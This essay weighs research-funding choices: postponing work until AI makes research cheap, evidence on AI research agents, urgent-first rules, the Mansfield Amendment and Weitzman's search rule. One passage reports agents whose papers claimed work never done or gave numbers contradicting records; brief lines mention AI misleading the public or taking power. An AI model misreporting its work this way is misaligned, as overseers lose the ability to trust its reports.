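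The essay acknowledges that nobody knows these dates exactly and that results may be useful to different degrees at different times. For example, an early finding about Uranus might influence the design of the spacecraft, so part of the answer would be useful much earlier. A reader added that technology that makes the study easier also makes it more likely that someone else will do it. A researcher who starts now may therefore be claiming credit for something others would soon have done.

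The test fits Project Uranus better than it fits Bostrom's eternal questions. People who want to understand the nature of reality for its own sake can enjoy the answer as soon as it is discovered, so the date of use is the date of discovery and the inequality never holds. Bostrom has to argue that a better answer later, and a better chance of having successors at all, are worth losing a few years of that enjoyment. That may well be true, but people who die in the meantime never get the answer.

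### The risk that the technology comes too late

An invented illustration shows how much depends on the date when the technology arrives. Suppose a project is worth V and costs C if a funder pays for it now. With the new technology it would cost only cC, where c is a fraction such as 0.1. The technology arrives in time with probability p, and if it doesn't, nobody does the project. Starting now gives V − C, and waiting gives p(V − cC) on average. Waiting is better when

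V < C(1 − pc) / (1 − p)

If C is 10 and c is 0.1, a project worth 50 gives these results:

| Chance that the technology arrives in time | Value of starting now | Average value of waiting | Waiting is better if the project is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 44.1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 24.5 | 19 |

The more a project is worth, the more certain a funder must be before postponing it. Greater certainty strengthens the case for waiting much more than a lower price does. At a probability of 0.9, making the project free instead of ten times cheaper would raise the threshold only from 91 to 100. Raising the probability to 0.99 while keeping the project ten times cheaper would raise the threshold to 901. People who argue for delay because AI will make research cheap are therefore stressing the less important factor, at least for valuable projects.

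The assumption that nobody does the project if the technology is late matters even more. Project Uranus takes five years by hand, and its results are needed in 15 years, so a funder could wait until year 10 and still finish on time without any new technology. With that fallback, waiting always costs less on average. But the fallback works only if there are still people in year 10 who can do the work. Enno Fischer's point that a field can lose its researchers and skills during a long wait is therefore a serious objection to postponement, even when the deadline is distant. A funder might do best to postpone most of the work and pay a few people to preserve the knowledge.

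### How close cheap research is

OpenAI's statement *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the most direct claim that such a technology is arriving. The company, which makes ChatGPT, said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this could also do research on AI safety.

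An AI intern still needs a human supervisor. People at OpenAI choose the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what they write. In tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. These figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, and an AI system did the classifying.

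The agents have improved quickly since then, according to the same company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, the share of tasks in which agents succeeded without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents remained weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and people often had to correct work that looked finished.

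AI agents are also expensive to run. TechRadar puts the median researcher's spending on agents at $2,400 a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. That figure doesn't show the cost of a finished result, since researchers may be getting far more done. The price of any given level of ability has also been falling fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on how society could get ready for very capable AI, estimated in March 2025 that running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of late 2022, had become 500 times cheaper in under three years. A funder probably won't have to wait long for today's agents to become cheap, but better ones may cost much more at first.

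A test by outsiders gives more helpful evidence about open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and a separate budget for experiments.

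The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both graders said the agents' first ideas resembled the ones the graders themselves had started with. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

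Criticism didn't help the agents much. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviewers caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again from a different idea. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

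Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though this agent used up all its credit in just over two days. Their study is small, and the original authors who graded the papers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also says some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Anthropic's strongest model wasn't available to the team for this kind of research. But the graders weren't rejecting papers that were almost good enough, and bias seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

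The study also shows how hard it is to estimate p, the chance that the technology arrives in time. Before the results came in, the team asked for predictions from twelve collaborators who knew the field and the set-up well. Their median estimate of a 30 percent chance of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance was reasonable, but most were wrong about which parts of research would be easy. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed all but one.

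A larger test in October had a similar outcome in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine leading agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the problems and the conditions that a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they claimed work that the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues saw less of this because the main agent in their runs caught the false results that its helpers reported. Even so, a funder who relies on agents will have to pay someone to check their work.

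A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), offers more encouraging evidence. AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, and two AI judges compared 202 of them with recent papers by people. The judges rated the agents' studies higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) and the people's papers slightly higher for novelty (7.45, against 7.05). AI judges may favour work by AI agents, which is a reason for some caution about the scores. The agents often chose familiar subjects and small variations on existing tests, and people still had to pick out the results that mattered.

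Bo had worried about this in 2014. He thought the important step in his examples was asking an interesting question, so AI would have to find good questions as well as answer old ones. Given the evidence from 2026, a funder can reasonably expect cheap help soon with a project whose question, data and standard of success are already clear. A project that is mainly about finding the right question is a worse candidate for waiting, unless it can wait a long time. None of these tests covered pure mathematics, Bostrom's main example, where checking an answer is often much easier than judging a paper on personas.

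Some fields will speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy particle physics and drug development. If they are right, the case for waiting is stronger for mathematics than for particle physics, which is almost the reverse of what critics of expensive science usually want.

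### Work that can't wait for better researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with part of Bostrom's argument. They think searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster, because the early work matters only until the AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want at least a few people to build up expertise. But they reject the idea that people can leave every problem except AI safety to a later superintelligence, and they describe several kinds of work that they think should not wait.

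Some challenges will come before AI can help with them. AI may become good at misleading the public before it becomes good at protecting the public, and a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. In these cases, the date of use in the Uranus test falls before the technology arrives. People can sometimes postpone that date. For example, a temporary agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System would give later generations, with better advisers, more time to decide how to settle other stars.

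In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes long before the problem does. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may affect how many armed drones countries build later. A funder who uses the test should therefore take U to be the last date on which an answer could still change the decision, which may be decades before the problem is serious. Precedents are the clearest example, because later negotiators often start from what their predecessors agreed.

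Time lags are a separate reason to start early. Negotiating a treaty, building an institution or training an official can take years, and even a brilliant adviser may not shorten that much. If a project has ten years of such delays, d can't fall below ten years, however fast the thinking becomes. Terms of office also last years, so the politicians and chief executives who have to use AI's advice may have been appointed, and learned what they know, well before it was available.

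The last exception depends on people not yet knowing who will win. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Both options give an average share of 20 percent, so a country would prefer the guarantee only if the first fifth were worth more to it than each later fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. They call the chance to agree beforehand a *veil of ignorance*, a term from political philosophy for choosing rules without knowing one's own position. They admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, which is a reason to study the problem before the winner is known.

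These arguments are about what may happen, and they are somewhat weaker if superintelligence is a century away. But most of them don't require it to be close; for example, a treaty can last sixty years whether or not AI improves.

### Digital minds, space and ageing

Companies are already building AI systems, and governments may soon have to decide whether any of them deserve protection. That is a reason not to leave research on *digital minds*, AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, to more capable successors, even though philosophers have argued for centuries about consciousness and nobody knows what makes a physical system conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse want researchers to work out now which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. For instance, giving each copy of an AI one vote would give most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

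A full theory of consciousness can perhaps wait, but rules for acting without one can't, because early rules may last. Relying entirely on AI for the answer would also be unwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have a commercial reason to train AI systems to deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. A government that postponed the question might later put it to AI advisers trained to give the answer their developers preferred. But bad rules adopted early can last as long as good ones, and some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take power from people. These are good reasons to delay granting rights, but they hardly justify delaying the research.

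In space research, the engineering half of Project Uranus can wait for better tools and spacecraft, but the question of who may own what the spacecraft bring back may not be able to wait. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any change. If they were right about the date, negotiators will need a study of property rights in asteroids in about a year, even if nobody mines an asteroid until 2060. If negotiators miss that date, as they often do, the researchers will have more time. But they can't count on a delay, and the study would cost very little compared with a spacecraft.

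Negotiators don't yet know which country or company will lead in space, so the veil of ignorance applies here too. They would give up almost nothing today by accepting a rule that requires wide international consent before anyone sends a mission to another star, but a company that has the probes ready will have much more to lose. Nobody needs to decide now how to divide the galaxy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary rules, or rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches a certain size.

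A long study of ageing involves a time lag that AI can't shorten. To learn how people's habits at 50 affect their health at 80, researchers have to follow the same people for 30 years. If they start now and need a year for the analysis, they finish in year 31. If they wait 6 years for a technology that cuts the analysis to a week, they finish in year 36. The sensible plan is to start collecting data now and leave the difficult analysis until later.

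This holds even though the study has no deadline and might look ideal to postpone. Researchers can store blood samples and measure them again with better instruments, but they can't go back and take samples from people as they were twenty years ago. Future AI might still find a way around the delay, perhaps by learning to predict old-age health from a few months of measurements, but checking those predictions against people who had grown old would require records that began decades earlier. A treatment that stopped most ageing within 15 years would make much of the study pointless, and a funder should allow for that possibility when deciding how much to spend.

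## How the rule can leave long shots with no money

A funder who postpones a project until better tools or a spacecraft arrive has some idea of when the wait will end. The urgent-first rule sets no such date. Its critics argue that exploratory research, meaning research begun without a defined application or a predictable result, would wait forever:

1. There are always urgent problems.
2. Research on those problems can use up the whole budget.
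3. The funder pays for nothing else until it has paid for that research.
4. So exploratory research gets nothing, this year and every year.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. It also applies to most long shots, because they are often exploratory. But a long shot aimed at an urgent problem, such as a completely new type of vaccine, could still get money.

### Emergencies that never end

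In autumn 1939, soon after Britain went to war with Germany, the writer and scholar C. S. Lewis preached to Oxford students about whether learning in wartime was like fiddling while Rome burns. In *Learning in War-Time*, Lewis (1939) answered that the war had only made people notice a danger they had always lived with. Even the nineteenth century, which people remember as tranquil, was full of emergencies. "Life has never been normal," he said. People had always had plausible reasons to put off cultural activities until some danger had passed, and if they had waited until they were secure, they would never have begun to look for knowledge.

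Particular emergencies end, but new ones arise. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and in 1981 American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS. A funder who had promised physicists money once smallpox was gone would soon have had a reason to break the promise. A funder can avoid this problem by naming the emergency in advance. Paying only for malaria research until there is a vaccine is harsh, but the physicists know what they are waiting for.

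Lewis's history supports the claim that urgent problems persist, but it doesn't show that they should take the whole budget. He thought people had never behaved as if they should, though he admitted that this didn't make them right. His own justification for scholarship was religious, which a public funder can't adopt, but one of his comparisons works without religion. People who live on a dangerous coast may have a duty to learn life-saving, and even to die rescuing a drowning man, but someone who wanted all other human activity to stop until everyone had learned to swim would be a "monomaniac". Most people would agree, but they might still disagree about how much of a budget should go to life-saving.

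### Starvation in a queue

Computer scientists call an endless wait of this kind *starvation*. An operating system often has more jobs than its processor can run at once, so it picks the job with the highest priority. If high-priority jobs keep arriving as fast as the processor can finish them, a low-priority job never runs, even though nobody has cancelled it. In the same way, a long shot can go unfunded forever without any reviewer deciding that it was a bad idea.

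Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 a year and receives urgent proposals worth 120 and long shots worth 20. Under strict priority, the urgent proposals get all 100 and the long shots get nothing. An extra 10 in the budget would also go to urgent work. A growing budget doesn't help the long shots if urgent demand grows just as fast. If both grew by 5 percent a year, after ten years the budget would be about 163 and the urgent proposals would total about 195. If urgent demand grew by only 3 percent a year, the budget would exceed it after about ten years, and the long shots would then get their first money, less than 2 out of 163.

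This leaves out the backlog. Each year the funder turns away urgent proposals worth 20. If all those applicants keep reapplying, after five years they form a queue worth 100. Suppose urgent problems then ease, and new urgent proposals fall to 90 a year. The funder now has 10 to spare each year, so it needs ten years to clear the queue before it can support any long shots.

The standard solution in computing is *aging*, in which the system raises a job's priority as it waits. A funder could start urgent proposals at 10 points and long shots at 4, and add a point for each year a proposal waits. After seven years, a long shot would have 11 points and would outrank any new urgent proposal.

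Aging would probably work less well for research than for computer jobs. An operating system normally aims to run every job eventually, but a funder should turn some proposals down for good. Aging would help a hopeless project as much as a brilliant one, so the funder would have to limit it to proposals that had passed a quality review. Rejected urgent proposals would age too. If new applications requested 140 each year and only 100 was available, waits would keep growing for everyone, including people with urgent work. Unlike a computer job, a research team may also have broken up after seven years without money.

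### A weighted score with the same result

Weighted priority is meant to avoid starvation, because other merits can outweigh urgency. Whether they can do so in practice depends on the weights and the pass mark. Suppose reviewers give each proposal a mark out of 10 for relevance to urgent problems and another for originality. Relevance counts for 70 percent of the score and originality for 30 percent, and the funder supports projects that score at least 7:

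0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × originality ≥ 7

A project with 10 for originality gets 3 points from it, so it needs a relevance mark of about 5.7 (4 / 0.7) to earn the other 4. A pure mathematics project with 2 for relevance can't score more than 4.4. But a project with full marks for relevance passes even with no originality. If the two counted equally, a project with 10 for originality would still need 4 for relevance. It could pass with no relevance only if originality counted for at least 70 percent.

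A funder could adopt this form and exclude exploratory research without meaning to, and might not notice. The effect gets worse if the funder raises the pass mark because money is short. With a pass mark of 8, a project with a perfect 10 for originality needs about 7.1 for relevance. This assumes that reviewers give a highly original project the 10 it deserves.

### Can urgent work use up everything?

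Even if urgent problems never run out, the fifty-first flood project may add very little. Strict priority still puts the weakest urgent project ahead of the best exploratory one, unless the funder also sets a minimum standard. In the example, if urgent proposals worth only 80 of the 120 meet that standard, the long shots can have all the money they ask for. A narrower definition of urgency, such as Jamie Shaw's, would have a similar effect.

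A minimum standard might not free much money if most proposals are good. Douglas Kell, a former head of one of Britain's research councils, says in *Mission-driven research is no substitute for discovery science* (2020) that UK funders were supporting barely 20 percent of applications when at least twice that share were of international quality. He concluded that more money would bring more economic benefit, with no sign yet of a falling return. His figures show a shortage of money, but they are weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because an excellent project can still make little difference to the economy. They cover applications of every kind, so they suggest that good exploratory projects also went unfunded.

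People don't move between fields as easily as money does. In 1970 NASA had to give up its Electronics Research Center in Massachusetts, and the US Department of Transportation took it over. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that only about 90 of the centre's some 250 physicists were expected to stay and work on transport. Some of the others may have preferred to leave, and the department may not have wanted them all, but the urgent problem gained fewer physicists than the old programme lost. This is a good argument against the urgent-first rule, but it doesn't protect funding for exploratory research, because a funder who moves a physicist's salary to transport ends the old project whether or not the physicist moves too.

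The weakest premise is that funders apply strict priority. Shaw observes that no major science funder supports only basic or only applied research. That is good evidence that basic research as a whole isn't left without money. But a funder can pay for plenty of basic research without backing any long shots, if it always chooses the next safe measurement in an established field. Governments don't always favour practical work either. The Soft Machines blog post *UK science policy in transition* describes how British governments of the late 1980s and 1990s withdrew support from applied research and research close to market, while stressing the importance of curiosity.

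In *Blue-sky research rarely casts the most light* (2020), the sociologist Steve Fuller challenges the idea that only curiosity-driven funding supports exploration. Like Flexner, he points to Louis Pasteur's work on practical problems. He also cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government set the project's goal, but the scientists worked with unusual freedom, little oversight and great uncertainty. If Fuller is right, a funder could spend everything on urgent problems and still pay for some exploratory research.

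A reader replied to Fuller that curiosity-driven research had made the Manhattan Project possible. This seems right, since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence for nuclear fission in 1938, before any bomb project existed to fund their work. Urgent programmes can support exploration close to their goals, but they also rely on earlier discoveries that nobody had connected with those goals.

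Kell's example of such a discovery is deep learning, the method behind most current AI. By his account, research on neural networks mostly stood still for almost two decades after larger networks proved very hard to train. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on them with limited funding until better algorithms, more data and faster computers made the method work. This is another success story, like the count's microscope, but it suggests that a little money can keep a field going, so the difference between a small budget and none is especially important.

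### The Mansfield Amendment

The United States tried something close to strict priority in its military research. In late 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This provision, section 203 of a defence spending law, became known as the Mansfield Amendment after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. It required military relevance rather than urgency, but it worked like strict priority because no amount of scientific merit could make up for a lack of relevance.

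Mansfield mainly wanted universities to depend less on the military. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported his estimate that the Defense Department would spend $311 million on basic research of the kind done in universities, against $277 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder. The department disputed the comparison. Mansfield hoped to cut military funding of academic research to a quarter of the NSF's, and to give Congress time to decide whether civilian agencies should make up the difference. He said it "would not be a national calamity" if Congress chose to let academic research shrink instead.

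Opportunity cost was another argument. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited spending for Congress, had concluded in an evaluation of Air Force research that work not closely related to the service's mission left less money for work that was. GAO was referring to basic research, so it wasn't asking the Air Force to fund only weapons.

The amendment's direct effect was small. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of these had money for that financial year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research budget. The Army rejected a project in mathematical theory that it had supported for 15 years, and the Air Force dropped 26 projects in nuclear physics. The Navy rejected research on preventing tooth decay because most of its personnel didn't stay long enough.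 The Air Force even disqualified studies of collisions between birds and aircraft, which seem clearly relevant to its work.

Decisions depended heavily on who judged the projects, because the department had issued no detailed criteria. Among projects with current funding, Army headquarters reversed 14 of the 28 rejections made by lower officials. The Navy first rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics, then raised the total to 47. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which read the law more broadly, rejected none of its projects. Funders who adopt an urgent-first rule would have the same difficulty deciding what counts as "urgent".

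Officials also had some freedom in how they described the work. Each had to write a paragraph showing that a project met the test, and almost any research could pass if the paragraph linked it to a military function in enough steps. Donald MacArthur, a senior Pentagon research official, told Physics Today that it was very difficult to make that connection in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

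*Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) reports on a study of all 111 military contracts active at Stanford University in February 1971. It shows how far the military's descriptions of projects could differ from the researchers'. One researcher was studying amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms have no regular arrangement. The Army's record linked the project to night-vision devices, but the researcher protested that his proposal, reports and publications had no connection with them. The Defense Department agreed that there was some truth in the claim that the amendment had provoked such differences. In these cases the military's staff relabelled the projects, and the professors continued their work as before.

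Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, critics of military influence on universities, thought the military purposes were real. The department received four to ten times as many proposals as it could fund, so it could choose the ones that suited it without telling anyone what to study. For instance, the Navy supported a particle accelerator at Stanford because it wanted the refrigeration technology, even though most of the physics had no apparent military use. Most of the contracts dated from before the amendment and already met its test, so the amendment changed little there. Exploratory research can survive a strict test, but only where it happens to need something the funder wants.

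The test had more influence when budgets shrank. The Air Force told Physics Today that the projects it might question were worth far less than the cut it had to make anyway, so it used section 203 mainly to decide which programmes would lose money. It also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law didn't require.

Some researchers found other support. Physics Today reported that the NSF asked for $10 million to cover new proposals in the 1971 fiscal year because it expected applications from people whom several agencies had dropped. The NSF also began paying for radio telescopes that the Defense Department had funded, according to a later Physics Today report. In 1972 it took over ARPA's materials science laboratories, according to DARPA's *Materials Science*, though the amendment may not have been the reason.

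The NSF was under pressure to be practical too. According to *The National Science Foundation*, the NSF's history of itself, the White House budget office offered the agency a $100 million increase if it would start a major programme of applied research on national problems. About half the increase could go to that programme, and the rest was for the agency's extra responsibilities under the amendment. In return, the NSF also agreed to phase out its grants to institutions and much of its education work.

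In the longer run, military support for university research fell much further than the 2 percent suggests. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that it dropped by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Afterwards, universities had fewer scientists, produced fewer new PhDs and did less research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

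Military aims also suffered. Fewer people with PhDs joined the defence industry, and in the most affected technologies, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline. The cuts might therefore have looked like a success after a few years. Gross and colleagues attribute them to "political pressures" broadly, so the amendment is probably only partly to blame. Some exploratory research continued, but the civilian rescue didn't make up for everything that was lost.

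### The European Research Council and Covid-19

The European Research Council (ERC) pays for research that scientists propose themselves. In 2020 Mauro Ferrari, who had become its president at the start of the year, wanted to make an exception for the Covid-19 emergency by creating a special programme against the disease. *ERC president quits after coronavirus row*, in Times Higher Education, quotes him as saying it was no time to worry too much about "bottom-up versus top-down research". The Scientific Council, which governs the ERC, unanimously rejected the idea.

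Ferrari resigned on 7 April and blamed the rejection of his plan. The council gave a different account in the ERC's *Resignation of Mauro Ferrari*, saying that its members had already passed a unanimous vote of no confidence in him and complaining that his outside work took too much of his time. It added that a special Covid programme was outside the ERC's remit.

The ERC therefore kept its way of funding exploratory research, but scientists still had money to study the virus. The Royal Society (2020) pointed out that the European Union had several other sources of funding specifically for coronavirus research. EMBO (2020), an organisation of life scientists, said that the flexibility of ERC grants was already helping scientists who worked on the virus. Both organisations speak for scientists who benefit from such grants, but the other funds make the ERC's decision much easier to defend,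 because without them it would have had to choose between its usual work and research on the pandemic.

Even if the council had agreed to Ferrari's proposal, long shots could have kept some funding, because the proposal concerned one disease and a special programme can leave most of a budget alone. They would have been in danger if the council had done the same for every later emergency, since Lewis was probably right that there will always be another one.

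### Britain's funding buckets

Exploratory research can also lose funding without any rule about urgency. Patrick Vallance, the British science minister, warned in June 2025 that curiosity-driven research is "the easiest thing to cut because you don't feel it for a long time". He told a conference in London that the damage appears 10, 20 or 30 years later, according to Times Higher Education's *Basic research funding ‘must be protected and grown’* (2025). Ministers who cut number theory will probably have retired by the time anyone notices the damage, whereas a government that cuts flood defences may have to answer for it after the next storm.

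Vallance said that Britain must protect this research and increase its funding "as the economy allows it to". That is a reasonable condition for a minister to set, but it lets the government delay the increase whenever money is short, and researchers can't be sure when the economy will be strong enough.

In December 2025 UKRI announced reforms based on its three funding buckets. It then paused some funding streams and redirected others according to the bucket it thought they belonged in. Times Higher Education's *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?* calls the result "pandemonium". Richard Jones, an emeritus professor at the University of Manchester, described the reforms as the biggest upheaval in British government research funding since the 1980s.

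New Zealand's government has moved the money of the Marsden Fund, which supported curiosity-driven research, into a "transition" fund run by a business ministry. The University of Auckland opinion piece *Science funding reforms put 'cart before horse'* (2026) calls this "death-by-stealth" and says that long-term research has lost a significant amount of money as a result. University researchers have a stake in this funding, but merging funds does make it harder for outsiders to see whether exploratory research has lost money.

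About half of UKRI's money still goes to curiosity-driven research, so exploratory research as a whole still gets substantial funding in Britain. But that half also pays for safe projects in well-established fields, so UKRI could keep the share the same while funding fewer long shots every year.

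## When a long shot is worth funding beside a safer project

A funder who cares about only one urgent problem may still have good reason to back a long shot, because there are often several ways to attack it. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for trying rival approaches when the searcher will use only the best result. He pictured the approaches as closed boxes. The searcher pays a fee to open a box, sees what is inside, and in the end keeps the most valuable prize found.

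### Weitzman's rule

Each project has a threshold, z, at which its cost equals its expected gain above z:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the project's cost, x is its payoff, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. A funder who already has a result worth z gains nothing, on average, by running the project. The rule is to start with the project that has the highest z, and to stop once the best result so far is worth more than the z of any remaining project.

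Suppose a health agency wants a vaccine against some disease and will use only the best one it gets. Project A, the safe one, would improve an existing vaccine. It costs £10 million and is equally likely to pay £100 million or £60 million. Project B, the long shot, would try a new type of vaccine. It costs £15 million and has a 10 percent chance of paying £300 million, but otherwise pays nothing. The figures don't include the effect of delay.

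A's threshold is 80, because 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10. B's is 150, because 0.1 × (300 − 150) = 15. So B goes first, although its average payoff is only 30 and A's is 80. The agency can check this by working out the expected net value of each plan:

- B first, then A if B fails: −15 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × (80 − 10) = 78
- A first, then B: −10 − 15 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 80 = 77
- A alone: 80 − 10 = 70

If B goes first and succeeds, the agency doesn't have to pay for A. If A goes first, B is still worth funding even when A achieves its better result of 100, so the agency pays for both every time. The difference between the first two plans is a 10 percent chance of saving 10.

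A project's worst results don't affect its place in the order. If A returned either 100 or nothing, its threshold would still be 80, though A alone would then be worth only 40. A project is worth running before the others because it might end the search. Weitzman therefore called projects with a low probability and a high payoff "prime candidates for early investigation".

Long shots still need a high payoff. For a project that costs c and either fails or yields R with probability p, the threshold is z = R − c/p. If two projects would yield the same R, the one with the better chance of success per pound goes first. A new type of vaccine that would work no better than the old one therefore gets no priority for being a long shot.

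Weitzman's own example includes delay, which makes the choice much closer. His safe technology, alpha, costs 15, takes one period and pays 100 or 55 with equal chance. The long shot, omega, costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20 percent chance of paying 240. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, use the same figures without delay and get an expected net value of 78 for starting with omega; starting with alpha would give 75. With interest at 10 percent per period, Weitzman gets 56.3 for omega first and 55.9 for alpha first. At 11 percent, by the same calculation, alpha goes first and omega isn't worth developing at all. A small change in how much the funder minds waiting can therefore determine whether a long shot is developed first or not at all.

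### Too little time and too little money

In the vaccine example, B adds 7 to the value of A alone if it runs second and 8 if it runs first, so the order changes the total by only 1. People who defend long shots should probably care more about whether funders support those projects than about when.

Whether the agency can include B depends on what it is short of:

| What the agency has | Best plan | Expected net value |
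|---|---|---|
| Time and money for both, one after the other | B, then A if B fails | 78 |
| Money for both, but time for only one round | Both at once | 77 |
| Money or staff for only one | A alone | 70 |

If the agency is short of time, it loses very little, because it can run the projects side by side. It gives up only the chance to cancel A after B succeeds. If it has money for only one project, it drops B, since B alone is worth 15 and A alone is worth 70. A funder who can run only some of the projects can't use Weitzman's order to choose them. That funder has to choose the best group first, then use the thresholds to order the projects within it.

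So a deadline by itself is a weak reason for dropping a long shot. A government that needs a vaccine within two years and has plenty of money should usually try more approaches at once, including some that will probably fail. But B is worth funding for that purpose only if it can finish within the two years, however large its potential benefit.

Deadlines on individual projects cause more trouble. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly Weitzman's rule can do when an option expires. In one version of its example, two projects each have a 1 percent chance of paying 100. The safer one costs 0.99 and pays 1 otherwise. The riskier one costs slightly less and otherwise pays nothing. Weitzman's rule funds the riskier project first because its threshold is slightly higher, 1.01 against 1. But the safer one is available only in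 the first round, so the funder loses the chance to fund it and ends up with an expected value of about 0.01 instead of 1.

The same thing could happen to the health agency if the team for project A took other jobs while B was running. Starting with B is worth 78 if A is certain to remain available, but only 15 if A is certain to disappear. The agency does better to start with A or run both at once if the chance of losing A is above about 1.6 percent, and few funders could be sure that the risk of losing a research team is lower than that.

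Qin and colleagues also offer a simple method for such cases. The funder picks a set of projects it can start before their deadlines, fixes the order in advance, and accepts the first result above a set level. The guarantee is modest, but on average this method gives at least half the value of the best possible plan, even if that plan can change course after every result.

### Exploring when the end is near

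Weitzman's problem is one of many in which people have to divide their effort between *exploration*, trying an option to learn how good it is, and *exploitation*, using the best option they already know. Beyhaghi and Cai note that his threshold is a special case of the Gittins index, a score for ranking such options.

Suppose a farm gets 80 tonnes a season from its usual seed. A new variety has a 10 percent chance of giving 300 tonnes every season, and otherwise gives nothing. The farmer can plant it everywhere for one season and go back to the usual seed if it fails. With ten seasons left, this plan gives 948 tonnes on average, against 800 from the usual seed. With four seasons left it is still slightly better, at 336 against 320. With three left it is worse, at 234 against 240, and with one left it gives 30 against 80.

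The new seed is just as likely to work in the last season as in the first, but a farmer who tries it later has fewer seasons in which to use the result. Exploring therefore loses value as the end approaches, which matters to AI safety researchers who expect only a few more years of useful work.

A deadline that rules out a large experiment may leave plenty of time for a small one. If the farmer can settle the question by planting the new seed on a tenth of the land, he loses about 5 tonnes in the first season. The test is then worth doing even with only two seasons left, with a total of 177 tonnes against 160 without it.

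The farm harvests something every season, whereas in Weitzman's problem no project brings any benefit until the search is over. Weitzman recognised that his rule could fail if projects brought benefits during the search. It might then be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits in the meantime, even if nobody expects to keep it. He also thought a binding time limit would favour less risky projects. Urgent problems are often like this, since people who are ill now need treatment while researchers look for something better. This supports funding relief first, but once the relief is running, the case for searching is as strong as before.

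### Hits-based giving

Philanthropists also argue for long shots. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky set out the idea of *hits-based giving* for Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He said the funder was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, and that it had no basic preference between safe and risky grants.

A hits-based funder adds up the results of all its grants, while Weitzman's searcher keeps only the best, so the funder's projects don't need to share a goal. But the funder can't count making a rival unnecessary as a benefit of a long shot, and has to judge the long shot by its own average result.

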